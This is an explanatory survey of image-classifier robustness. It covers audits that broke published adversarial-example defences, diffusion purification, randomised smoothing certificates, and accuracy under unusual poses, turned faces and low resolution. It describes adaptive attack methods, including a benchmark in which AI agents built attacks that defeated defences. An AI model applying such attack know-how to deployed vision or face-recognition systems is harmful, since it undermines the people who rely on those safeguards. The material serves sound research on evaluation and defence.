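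Their method for several of them was to treat "attacked" as one more class. Let $z_j$ be the classifier's scores, and let $d$ be the detector's score, which is positive when it suspects an attack. The extra class gets the score

$$(d+1)\,\max_j z_j$$

If the classifier scores an image 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, a detector score of 0.5 gives "attacked" the highest score, 6, and the system rejects the image. A detector score of −0.5 gives "attacked" a score of 2, so the system answers "cat". An attacker who finds a change that gives "dog" the highest score will fool both the classifier and the detector.

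One detector, a network trained with an extra class for attacked digits, caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of it. An attack tailored to the detector succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean length of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Keeping the network secret hardly helped, since an attacker who trained a copy on separate data succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 4% longer than those needed against an undefended network.

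Another detector relied on the outer pixels of MNIST digits, which are almost always exactly zero and which ordinary attacks change. This difference is not a general property of attacks, since an attacker can leave those pixels alone and the difference does not exist on CIFAR-10.

A third detector ran the network 30 times on each image with random units switched off, and rejected the image if the network's answers varied. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks when the attacker did not know about it, and still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first adapted their attack. They then beat it by changing the quantity that the attack maximised.

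### The audits of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed, without proof, to be robust against attackers with full access. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below the claimed level.

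By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen of these defences, twelve for images and one for speech, to cover a range of ideas. They got past all thirteen using only known techniques, with simpler attacks than the inventors had tried (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020).

The table gives robust accuracy for some of the defences in the two audits. All but two were tested on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. Random resizing was tested on an ImageNet classifier, and the varied ensemble faced a smaller budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

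| Defence | Reported | After a tailored attack | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour values recoded as strings of 0s and 1s, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, purification by a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Only the largest values in each layer kept, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
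| Many networks combined through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble trained to give varied answers | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Image blended with random others, with adversarial training | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net, which drops random pixels and fills them in | 35% | 15% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Often the original test stopped the attack too early. The test of the varied ensemble, for example, used ten attack steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different kind of attack lowered it to zero.

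Adding a defence to adversarial training could lower accuracy under attack. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, but combining it with the recoding of colour values gave only 30%. A version of ME-Net with adversarial training fell to 32%, though the same network reaches over 40% without ME-Net's pixel-dropping. This is probably because gradient masking also weakened the attacks used in training, so the network was never trained on the hard cases.

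Not every defence lost all its accuracy. One of the thirteen, a set of adversarially trained detectors, kept 37% accuracy, down from 55%, while rejecting 5% of clean images. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could reduce its accuracy much further, because the design was simple and adding attack steps made little difference. Tests of this kind can support little more than a reasoned judgement like theirs.

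### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models revived purification because they produce far better pictures than earlier generators. The defence first adds random noise to the image over a number of steps:

$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is fresh noise and $\beta_t$ is a small number that sets how much of it each step adds. The model then removes the noise in stages, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to overwhelm the attacker's change, and the model is meant to restore the visible content. This fails if there is too little noise to remove the attack or so much that it erases the object.

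The best-known version is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which beat earlier purifiers on CIFAR-10 by at least 11 points in a test that combined BPDA with EOT. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, then measured it in several ways with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.5% |
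| PGD with EOT, slope from a numerical equation solver | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, slope from a shortened denoising process | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT, slope from a shortened denoising process | 46.8% |

Calculating the exact slope takes too much memory because it requires storing every denoising step. Lee and Kim removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and calculated the slope through those. The same approach cut the accuracy under attack of another diffusion purifier, GDMP, from 75.6% to 24.1%. At 46.8%, DiffPure is less robust than the best adversarially trained networks of 2019.

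BPDA does badly here because a diffusion model changes even a clean image considerably, so treating it as if it changed nothing gives a poor gradient estimate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) contrasts this with blurring and JPEG compression, which change the image much less. It also finds that purification seldom restores the network's original response, and more often smooths the attacker's change into something weaker.

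Later work has not settled how robust these purifiers are. *ADBM* (2024) argues that earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure were still too weak, and recommends using exact slopes with many steps and random draws, despite the extra computation. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two diffusion purifiers under DiffBreak, an attack that makes broad, smooth changes a denoiser tends to keep. DiffBreak does not keep within the usual limit on how much each colour value can change, so this result does not supersede the 46.8%. *TARO* also proposes a purifier that holds up better, but the evidence comes from its inventors' own tests, as did the early evidence for most of the defences above.

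### A defence that looked different

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, which would still be records.

The defence makes copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds noise, small shifts and colour changes, and gives the network all of them at once. It also takes a prediction from many layers inside the network, because an attack that makes the final layer see a car often leaves the middle layers seeing a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that one fooled layer can't outvote the others. In an invented case with three layers, the scores are:

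| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 1 |
| Layer B | 4 | 1 |
| Layer C, fooled | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 3 | 7.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −3 |

Averaging the layers' scores picks the car. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, which gives the dog and the car 0 and −4 in layer A, 0 and −3 in B, and −20 and 0 in C. It then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers, which is zero here, and takes the middle value for each class. This is 0 for the dog and −3 for the car, so the dog wins. With more layers, the released code takes the third-highest value instead.

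Fort and Lakshminarayanan also made a less common argument that the robustness was real. When they altered an image without limit to raise its score for a class, the result looked like that class to a person. This often happens with adversarially trained networks but not with ordinary ones, so it suggested that the attack was working properly.

The first re-evaluation, in November 2024, reported accuracy near zero, but its code had a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the bug, which the attackers had promptly acknowledged, and reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence.

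The corrected evaluation, by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found most of the robustness missing. Fixing the random choices made the error surface much smoother, so the randomness had been hiding the slope. They also rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was sure to have an error nearby, and ran the original attack on it. The attack found the error only 60% of the time. They then strengthened the attack in stages:

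| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Change computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Slopes also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a second attack brought the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. The test used only 100 images and the publicly released training code, so it does not directly measure the larger models behind the 72% and 78% claims. But Fort's own figure for a larger model is also far below the original 48%. The large drop when the attack bypasses CrossMax suggests that masking is the main cause.

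Fort objects that some successful attacks fool people too. At a lecture, most of the audience chose the same labels as the network, calling an altered picture of a house a road and an altered picture of the sea a mountain. The two pictures were specially selected and the audience had a short list of possible answers, so the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own altered images visibly resembled the new class and others did not.

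### Can software do the breaking?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether AI agents can design such attacks. They started from 612,495 papers and used a simple text classifier to find about 10,000 on adversarial machine learning. GPT-4o cut these to 1,652 possible defences. The researchers then picked 211 that had public code and differed from one another. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, which left 46 papers with 51 working implementations. The researchers also added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a Google self-study course.

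An agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half of what it is on clean images. In the March 2025 preprint, the best agent on real research code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences (about 21%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the course exercises, breaking 18 of 24. In the version published at the ICML conference that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Part of that rise comes from combining agents, since Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. The project's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what they could break now.

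The failures had more to do with software than with robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained a gradient from 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Those 16 may be no stronger than the others. A successful attack isn't always conclusive either, since the benchmark may use a simplified version of the defence or poor settings.

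Human attackers can fail for equally uninformative reasons, so even many failed attacks do not rule out a better one. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier left accuracy at 69%, higher than without the attack. The attack's changes had about as much effect as random noise, so the result is not evidence that the purifier is robust. A later attack on a diffusion purifier succeeded, but it took two days on two data-centre graphics processors.

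### Randomised smoothing

A proof can close that gap. Randomised smoothing takes a network $f$, usually trained on noisy images, and runs it on many copies of the picture with different random noise. The answer is the class that wins most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\left[f(x+z)=c\right],\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

If the top class wins with probability $p$ on the original image, then after a change $\delta$ it still wins with probability at least

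$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution's cumulative function. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the noisy copies that get the top class from those that don't, and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. That boundary is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away. Until the image reaches it, the top class keeps more than half the votes, so no other class can win. The certified radius is therefore

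$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16 in Euclidean distance. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has length $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$, which exceeds the radius. At that distance the formula guarantees the top class only 12.5% of the votes, so the prediction might stay the same, but the proof no longer guarantees it. The radius covers any change of up to 5/255 per value. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the same radius would not cover a change of even 1/255 to every value.

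More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers $p$. A standard deviation of 0.5, for example, is half the distance from black to white.

The certificate also takes many runs, because the system can only estimate $p$ by sampling. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$ with 99.9% confidence. Raising that bound to 0.99 takes 688 unanimous runs. With 1,000 runs, the radius at $\sigma=0.5$ can't exceed 1.23, however good the network is. Covering the full 1.74 would take about 27,300 unanimous runs for a single picture, whereas an ordinary classifier needs one run. Researchers commonly use about 100,000 runs per picture, which raises the limit to about 1.9.

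Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a radius of at least a given size. It is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, apart from a small chance of sampling error, whereas robust accuracy is an upper limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 in 2019. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. A change of 4/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 image has a length of 6.1, about twelve times the 0.5 radius. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists small radii and heavy computation as the method's main weaknesses.

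*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack as one built to defeat certified defences. A correct proof rules out errors within the certified distance, so such an attack has to make a larger change that people still overlook or accept as natural.

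## Experiments that change the viewpoint or the pose of the face

Even a one-pixel shift usually changes a picture's colour values by more than typical perturbation budgets allow, so a network's tolerance to objects that have moved, tilted or turned has to come from its design or its training images.

### Why a shift is easier than a turn

If a cat moves ten pixels to the right in a picture, a convolutional network's filter responses move with it. The last stages average these responses over the whole picture, which discards most of the information about position. This makes the network tolerant of shifts, but not completely, because many layers keep the responses at only some positions, and a small shift changes which responses they keep. The network has no similar built-in tolerance of rotation. A filter for vertical edges responds weakly to the same edge tilted 45 degrees, so the network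 needs other filters, which it learns only if some training pictures contain tilted objects.

Data augmentation creates new training pictures by randomly cropping, mirroring or tilting existing ones, which only rearranges pixels that are already there. Rotation in depth turns the object itself relative to the camera, revealing some surfaces and hiding others. A photograph of the front of a chair doesn't show its back, so rearranging the pixels can't produce the rear view. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that networks trained on tilted copies did well on tilted pictures but still made errors on objects turned in depth.

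### Small tilts and shifts of flat pictures

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to roughly a tenth of their size. Only three numbers define each change (one angle and two distances), so the researchers could try 775 combinations on each picture. The "worst" columns count a picture as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly, and the "random" columns use randomly chosen changes.

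| Training | ImageNet: unaltered | Random | Worst | CIFAR-10: unaltered | Random | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| Without random crops | 70.8% | 59.1% | 16.5% | 90.3% | 54.6% | 1.9% |
| With random tilts and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| On the worst of ten tilts and shifts | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
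| Adversarial training on colour changes | – | – | – | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |

Convolution evidently provides only part of a network's tolerance to shifts. When the attacker could shift ImageNet pictures but not tilt them, the network trained with random crops reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 45.2% for the one trained without them. Adversarial training on colour changes barely helped on CIFAR-10, and it reduced worst-case accuracy on MNIST digits from 26.0% to 1.2%.

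Tilting a picture also pushes its corners out of the frame, which could explain some of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained and tested networks on pictures with a wide black border, so that tilting cut nothing off. ImageNet accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 15.4%.

Gradient attacks are poor at finding the changes in angle and position that cause errors. A 200-step gradient search left the standard ImageNet network with 63.1% accuracy, while trying ten random changes left it with 47.8%. The error has many local maxima across angles and positions, and the search gets stuck on them. An attacker therefore needs neither the model's parameters nor much computation, and a tester who relies on gradients will overestimate robustness.

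### Familiar objects at unfamiliar angles

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. Inception-v3 labelled 83% of the renders correctly from ordinary angles, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs. When the researchers randomized each object's position, distance and rotation, the network labelled only 3.09% of renders correctly for the median object. Its accuracy from ordinary angles indicates that the artificial look of the renders did not cause these errors.

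That figure overstates the effect of rotation, because random distances left many objects small in the frame. A second test changed one setting at a time, starting from poses that the network had labelled correctly. A random new pitch (forward or backward tilt) caused an error in 83% of cases, and a random new yaw (left or right turn) in 69%. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch or 10 degrees of yaw. But the starting poses came from the random renders, so many may already have been close to failure.

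Alcorn and colleagues also found that AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently mislabelled. This is little evidence of shared weaknesses, since AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of random poses.

Later networks did better but still lost accuracy. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks and found an average drop of 29.5% from upright to unusual poses. The best network, trained on a very large collection of images, had a drop of 14.5%.

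Ollikka and colleagues compared networks with people on rendered pictures of 51 objects, shown without a background, both upright and in unusual poses. Each picture came with two names to choose from, so guessing would give 50%. Five leading vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on objects in unusual poses, while people scored 98.9% on the unusual poses. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because another network, EfficientNet, had mislabelled almost half of the pictures of unusual poses. On the rest, the five networks still averaged only 80.0%.

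People needed time to recognize turned objects well. When they saw an object for 40 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, their accuracy was 69.8%. It rose to 88.4% at 150 milliseconds. Misleading details caused the networks' mistakes more often than people's. For example, all the networks called a stretcher a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches.

Some chatbots that accept images did much better than the vision networks. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on the turned objects and GPT-4o scored 84.8%, although Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%. These models are now several generations old. Gemini's score shows that a deep network could already recognize objects in unusual poses in 2024, at least when it had only two names to choose from.

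### ObjectNet and the dispute over its scores

Rendered objects allow exact control, but real photographs contain clutter, shadows and worn or unusual examples. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid 5,982 crowd workers to photograph household objects at home. An app assigned each worker one of four rooms, one of 50 object rotations and a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). A box drawn over the phone's camera view showed the required pose, and workers could usually match the rotation to within about 20 degrees. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. These cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

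On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% of the ObjectNet pictures right. Retraining its last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised this to 39%, and 64 pictures per class raised it to 50%. On other image collections, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points, so retraining on a few pictures in the new style did not remove the difficulty.

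The angle's share of the drop is less clear. Barbu and colleagues report a gap of 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and gaps of 15 points each for viewpoint and room. They ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, which creates a gap even if the setting makes no difference. With about 40 photographs per class in each room and 29% accuracy, chance alone would usually put the best room well over ten points above the worst. The ranking affects how much of the drop is attributed to each cause, but not the size of the overall drop.

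Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the test mixed two tasks. The networks were trained on ImageNet pictures, which mostly show one object, but tested on whole ObjectNet scenes, some of which show several. A network could therefore correctly name an object in the picture and still be marked wrong. Borji drew a box around the intended object in all 18,574 pictures of the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 percentage points over the published figures. For bananas, one of the easiest classes once boxed, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

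Borji found a gain of 20 to 30 points when running both versions with the same code, because that code gave lower scores on whole scenes than Barbu and colleagues had published. Borji suggests that Barbu and colleagues may have averaged predictions over several altered copies of each picture. Even adding 25 points to the best published scores would leave them below the scores on ImageNet.

The boxes also help the networks by enlarging the object and removing the need to find it, while the ImageNet scores used for comparison came from unboxed pictures. The problem of several objects also affects ImageNet. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that a third of its validation pictures need more than one label. Borji's correction therefore shows that the original drop was larger than the real loss in recognition, but comparing boxed ObjectNet scores with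 ordinary ImageNet scores doesn't measure that loss correctly either.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Large models trained on captioned web images have since closed most of the gap. Without training on ObjectNet, they choose the class name whose embedding is closest to the picture's. The table gives their scores on the 113 shared classes.

| Model | ObjectNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 88.2% | 85.4% |
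| SigLIP 2, largest version | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| DINOv3 with a text encoder | 80.5% | 82.3% |
| Seed-ViT | 79.2% | 83.6% |

The first two rows come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), the third from *DINOv3* (2025) and the fourth from *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). ObjectNet and ImageNet have different classes, so a higher score on ObjectNet doesn't mean that odd angles have become easier than ordinary ones. The best model's score falls to 79.0% when the test covers all 313 kinds of object. An overall score also can't show whether a model got better at handling rotation or at handling clutter or rare designs. But the claim that recognition collapses on such photographs no longer holds for the best models.

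In recent tests, multimodal models also had trouble judging the rotation itself. *RotBench* (2025) found that leading models reliably recognised upright pictures as upright, but none could reliably tell a clockwise quarter turn from an anticlockwise one. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) showed models an object before and after a turn. Nine open models detected the turn with 84.2% accuracy on average, but scored 37.1% and 39.2% on two questions about the size of the turn. Guessing would give 33.3% on these questions, and people scored 93.3% and 88.9%.

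A model can name an object and still fail questions about its rotation. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many models could read text in a rotated picture, yet almost never predicted what the original picture would show after the same rotation. Part of the reason may be that training a network to give a chair the same label from every side rewards it for ignoring the angle. A robot that has to grasp the chair needs the angle as well as the label.

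### Turned faces

A turned head causes trouble before a face recognition network has computed anything. Take a simplified head with the eyes 3 cm to either side of the centre line and the tip of the nose 3 cm in front of them. After a yaw of θ, a point that was $X$ cm to the side and $Z$ cm forward appears at

$$x = X\cos\theta + Z\sin\theta$$

When a face turns 45 degrees to the side, its eyes appear 4.2 cm apart instead of 6, and the tip of the nose lines up with one of them. The alignment step can shift, rotate or enlarge the picture, but it can't return both the eyes and the nose to their standard positions. Enlarging the face until the eyes are the right distance apart makes it 41% too tall. Pitch distorts vertical distances in the same way and moves the tip of the nose towards the eyes or the mouth. If the turn hides an eye, the software has to estimate its position, and a bad estimate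 misplaces the whole crop.

The network combines whatever is visible of the face into one embedding. Kim and colleagues point out that these embeddings mix all the cues in a face, so a system can't just remove the part that describes the pose. For angles that are rare in the training data, the embeddings of two photographs of one person may be far apart, and those of two strangers in profile too close.

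Researchers mostly measure the effect of pose with two sets of paired photographs, CFP-FP and CPLFW. CFP-FP compares frontal photographs of celebrities with profile ones. According to *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), it has 3,500 same-person pairs and 3,500 different-person pairs from 500 people. CPLFW is a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild with larger differences in pose. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) reports that it has two or three pictures per person. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) uses both sets to compare several methods that were all trained on the same collection of about 490,000 photographs.

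| Method | Labeled Faces in the Wild | CFP-FP | CPLFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.37% | 97.24% | 90.33% |
| AdaFace | 99.42% | 96.44% | 90.02% |
| UniFace | 99.57% | 97.04% | 90.58% |
| BagNet-17 | 98.35% | 92.53% | 83.57% |

ArcFace's error rate is 0.6% on the original test, 2.8% on CFP-FP and 9.7% on CPLFW. BagNet-17 processes a face only in patches 17 pixels wide, but it classifies 92.5% of CFP-FP pairs correctly. A network can therefore get much of that test right without relating the overall shape of a frontal face to that of a profile.

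A system with a high CFP-FP score may still have trouble with pose. One photograph in every pair is frontal, but a ceiling camera may never capture a frontal view. In the other photograph, the head is turned mostly in yaw. The score also reflects a single lenient threshold, and CFP-FP, like Labeled Faces in the Wild, has too few pairs to test strict ones. Independent government tests, covered in a later section, include profile photographs at much stricter settings.

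Poor image quality makes the problem worse. Suppose a same-person pair scores 0.74 with a threshold of 0.60, and that turning the head and blurring the picture each lower the score by 0.10. The pair still matches at 0.64 after either change alone, but both together lower the score to 0.54, and the system rejects the pair. Experiments on objects also suggest that such losses combine, since Abbas and Deny found that changing an object's size as well as its rotation lowered every network's accuracy more than rotation alone. The lower scores on CPLFW don't show how much each cause contributes in faces, because its photographs may differ from those in CFP-FP in more than pose.

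### Training on more views

The most direct remedy is to add the missing views to the training set. Alcorn and colleagues did this for AlexNet with renders of their 30 objects in poses that had caused errors. The median error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven objects that the network had not trained on, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned what those 30 objects look like from every side, and 30 is too few to show whether training on thousands would have helped it generalize.

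Video is an easier source of new views, because objects and cameras move. Further training on 22 million captioned videos raised the ObjectNet score of the largest *Perception Encoder* model from 87.1% to 88.2%. The captions were unusually detailed, so the new views may not explain the whole gain.

A network's robustness to tilts and shifts depends on which altered pictures it trains on. Engstrom and colleagues report that random changes during training added only 1.5 points to worst-case accuracy on ImageNet and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten points. Trying ten changes per picture and training on the one with the largest error added 21 points to worst-case accuracy without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures, though training took about six times as long.

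*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) extends this idea to rotation in depth. The method, called VIAT, needs a way to render each training object from any side. It uses neural radiance fields, which are networks that learn the colour and density of every point in a scene from photographs taken at many angles. In simplified form, the training objective is

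$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{p_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\left[J(\theta,R_i(v),y_i)\right]$$

where $R_i(v)$ is the picture of object $i$ from viewpoint $v$, and $p_i$ is a distribution over viewpoints. The inner step looks for whole regions of harmful viewpoints instead of a single one, and the outer step trains the network on pictures from those regions mixed with ordinary ImageNet photographs.

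Models trained with VIAT recognized objects kept out of training more accurately from harmful viewpoints than models trained on ordinary or random views, and those two kinds of training helped little. The harmful viewpoints were found by VIAT's own search and an earlier one, so the result doesn't measure accuracy on everyday photographs. VIAT also needs many photographs of each training object. It uses a faster version of radiance fields because *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes the standard version as extremely slow to train and render.

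### Correcting the pose or combining frames

Face recognition systems can also use a generative model to turn a profile into a frontal view, which the ordinary network then compares with the enrolled photograph. This fixes the alignment problem, and because faces are roughly symmetrical, the model can use the visible half of the face as a guide to the hidden half. It guesses the rest of the hidden half from other people's faces. A convincing frontal picture may therefore contain features that the person doesn't have, which could raise the match score for a stranger as well as for the right person.

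KP-RPE gives the recognition network the positions of facial landmarks, such as the eyes and mouth, so that the network can allow for a badly aligned face. It scores 95.40% on CPLFW, the highest result in the comparison in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, where ArcFace scores 90.33%. The models in that comparison were not all trained on the same data, so the landmarks may not account for the whole difference.

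When a camera records several frames, the system can average their embeddings. As a simple model, let the embedding of frame $i$ be $m+s+r_i$, where $m$ represents the person, $s$ is an error common to all the frames and $r_i$ is an error specific to one frame. The average of $n$ frames is

$$m+s+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i$$

If the frame-specific errors are independent, averaging over $n$ frames shrinks them roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it does not reduce the error common to all frames. Averaging therefore helps if the person turns their head during the recording, but much less if every frame comes from the same high angle.

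The benchmarks IJB-B and IJB-C allow systems to combine images of a person, because they compare sets of images instead of single photographs. *DecoyFace* (2026), a system that disguises faces to protect privacy, accepts 93.35% of same-person comparisons on IJB-C at a false match rate of one in 10,000. The paper doesn't report how much of this result comes from combining images.

Engstrom and colleagues measured a similar effect for objects by taking a vote among a network's predictions for several slightly tilted and shifted copies of one picture. Voting, combined with training on the worst of ten such changes, raised worst-case accuracy to 56% on ImageNet and 82% on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 53% and 71% from the training alone. Those copies all show the same side of the object, whereas frames of a turning head can show parts of the face that a single photograph misses.

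## Experiments that lower the resolution

The number of pixels on a distant face depends on the camera's resolution and the width of the scene it covers. If a picture is $P$ pixels wide and shows a strip of the scene $w$ metres wide, eyes 63 mm apart have an interpupillary distance of

$$0.063\times\frac{P}{w}\ \text{pixels}$$

A camera that records images 1,920 pixels wide and covers a scene 20 metres across captures 96 pixels per metre. At that resolution, a person's eyes are about 6 pixels apart and the whole face is roughly 15 pixels wide. If the person turns 45 degrees to the side, the distance between the eyes falls to about 4 pixels. To get 64 pixels between the eyes, the same camera would have to cover less than 2 metres, about the width of a double door.

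*Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual guidelines for the number of pixels between the eyes. A US forensic standards body advises 64 to 128, international standards separate high from low resolution at 50, and a European standard for security cameras sets a minimum of 25. The camera in the example gives about a quarter of the European minimum.

### Shrinking a photograph and capturing a distant face

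Shrinking a picture replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with their average. A row of pixels with values 100, 140, 60 and 100 averages 100, as does a row of four 100s, so the two rows look the same in the small picture. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours but keeps the number of pixels the same, so a large blurred picture may hold no more detail than a small sharp one. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so a face 15 pixels wide spans about two blocks, and it stores the fine patterns in each block only roughly, or drops them.

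Siddiqui and Rafi (2026), in *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)*, describe a surveillance picture $y$ of a scene $x$ as

$$y=(x*k)\downarrow_s+\,n$$

Here $k$ is the blur from the lens and movement, $\downarrow_s$ is the loss of pixels and $n$ is noise. In a real recording, all three are unknown. Researchers who shrink a sharp photograph choose the first two and often leave out the noise. Shrinking also averages away much of the noise in the original photograph. A shrunken mugshot is therefore cleaner than a real distant face of the same size, and the person in it still faces the camera. Tests on shrunken photographs probably overstate how well a system works on real footage.

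### Blurred and pixelated objects

The standard test for objects is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation pictures, including several kinds of blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions. The usual score, which *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) sets out, divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet:

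$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

$E_{c,s}$ is the error rate for corruption $c$ at strength $s$. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better.

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than the older AlexNet on both sharp and degraded pictures, but the improvement is proportionally smaller on degraded ones. It makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on sharp pictures, 75% as many under defocus blur and 77% as many under pixelation. ResNet-50 still gets about 55% of the pixelated pictures wrong, compared with 24% of the sharp ones.

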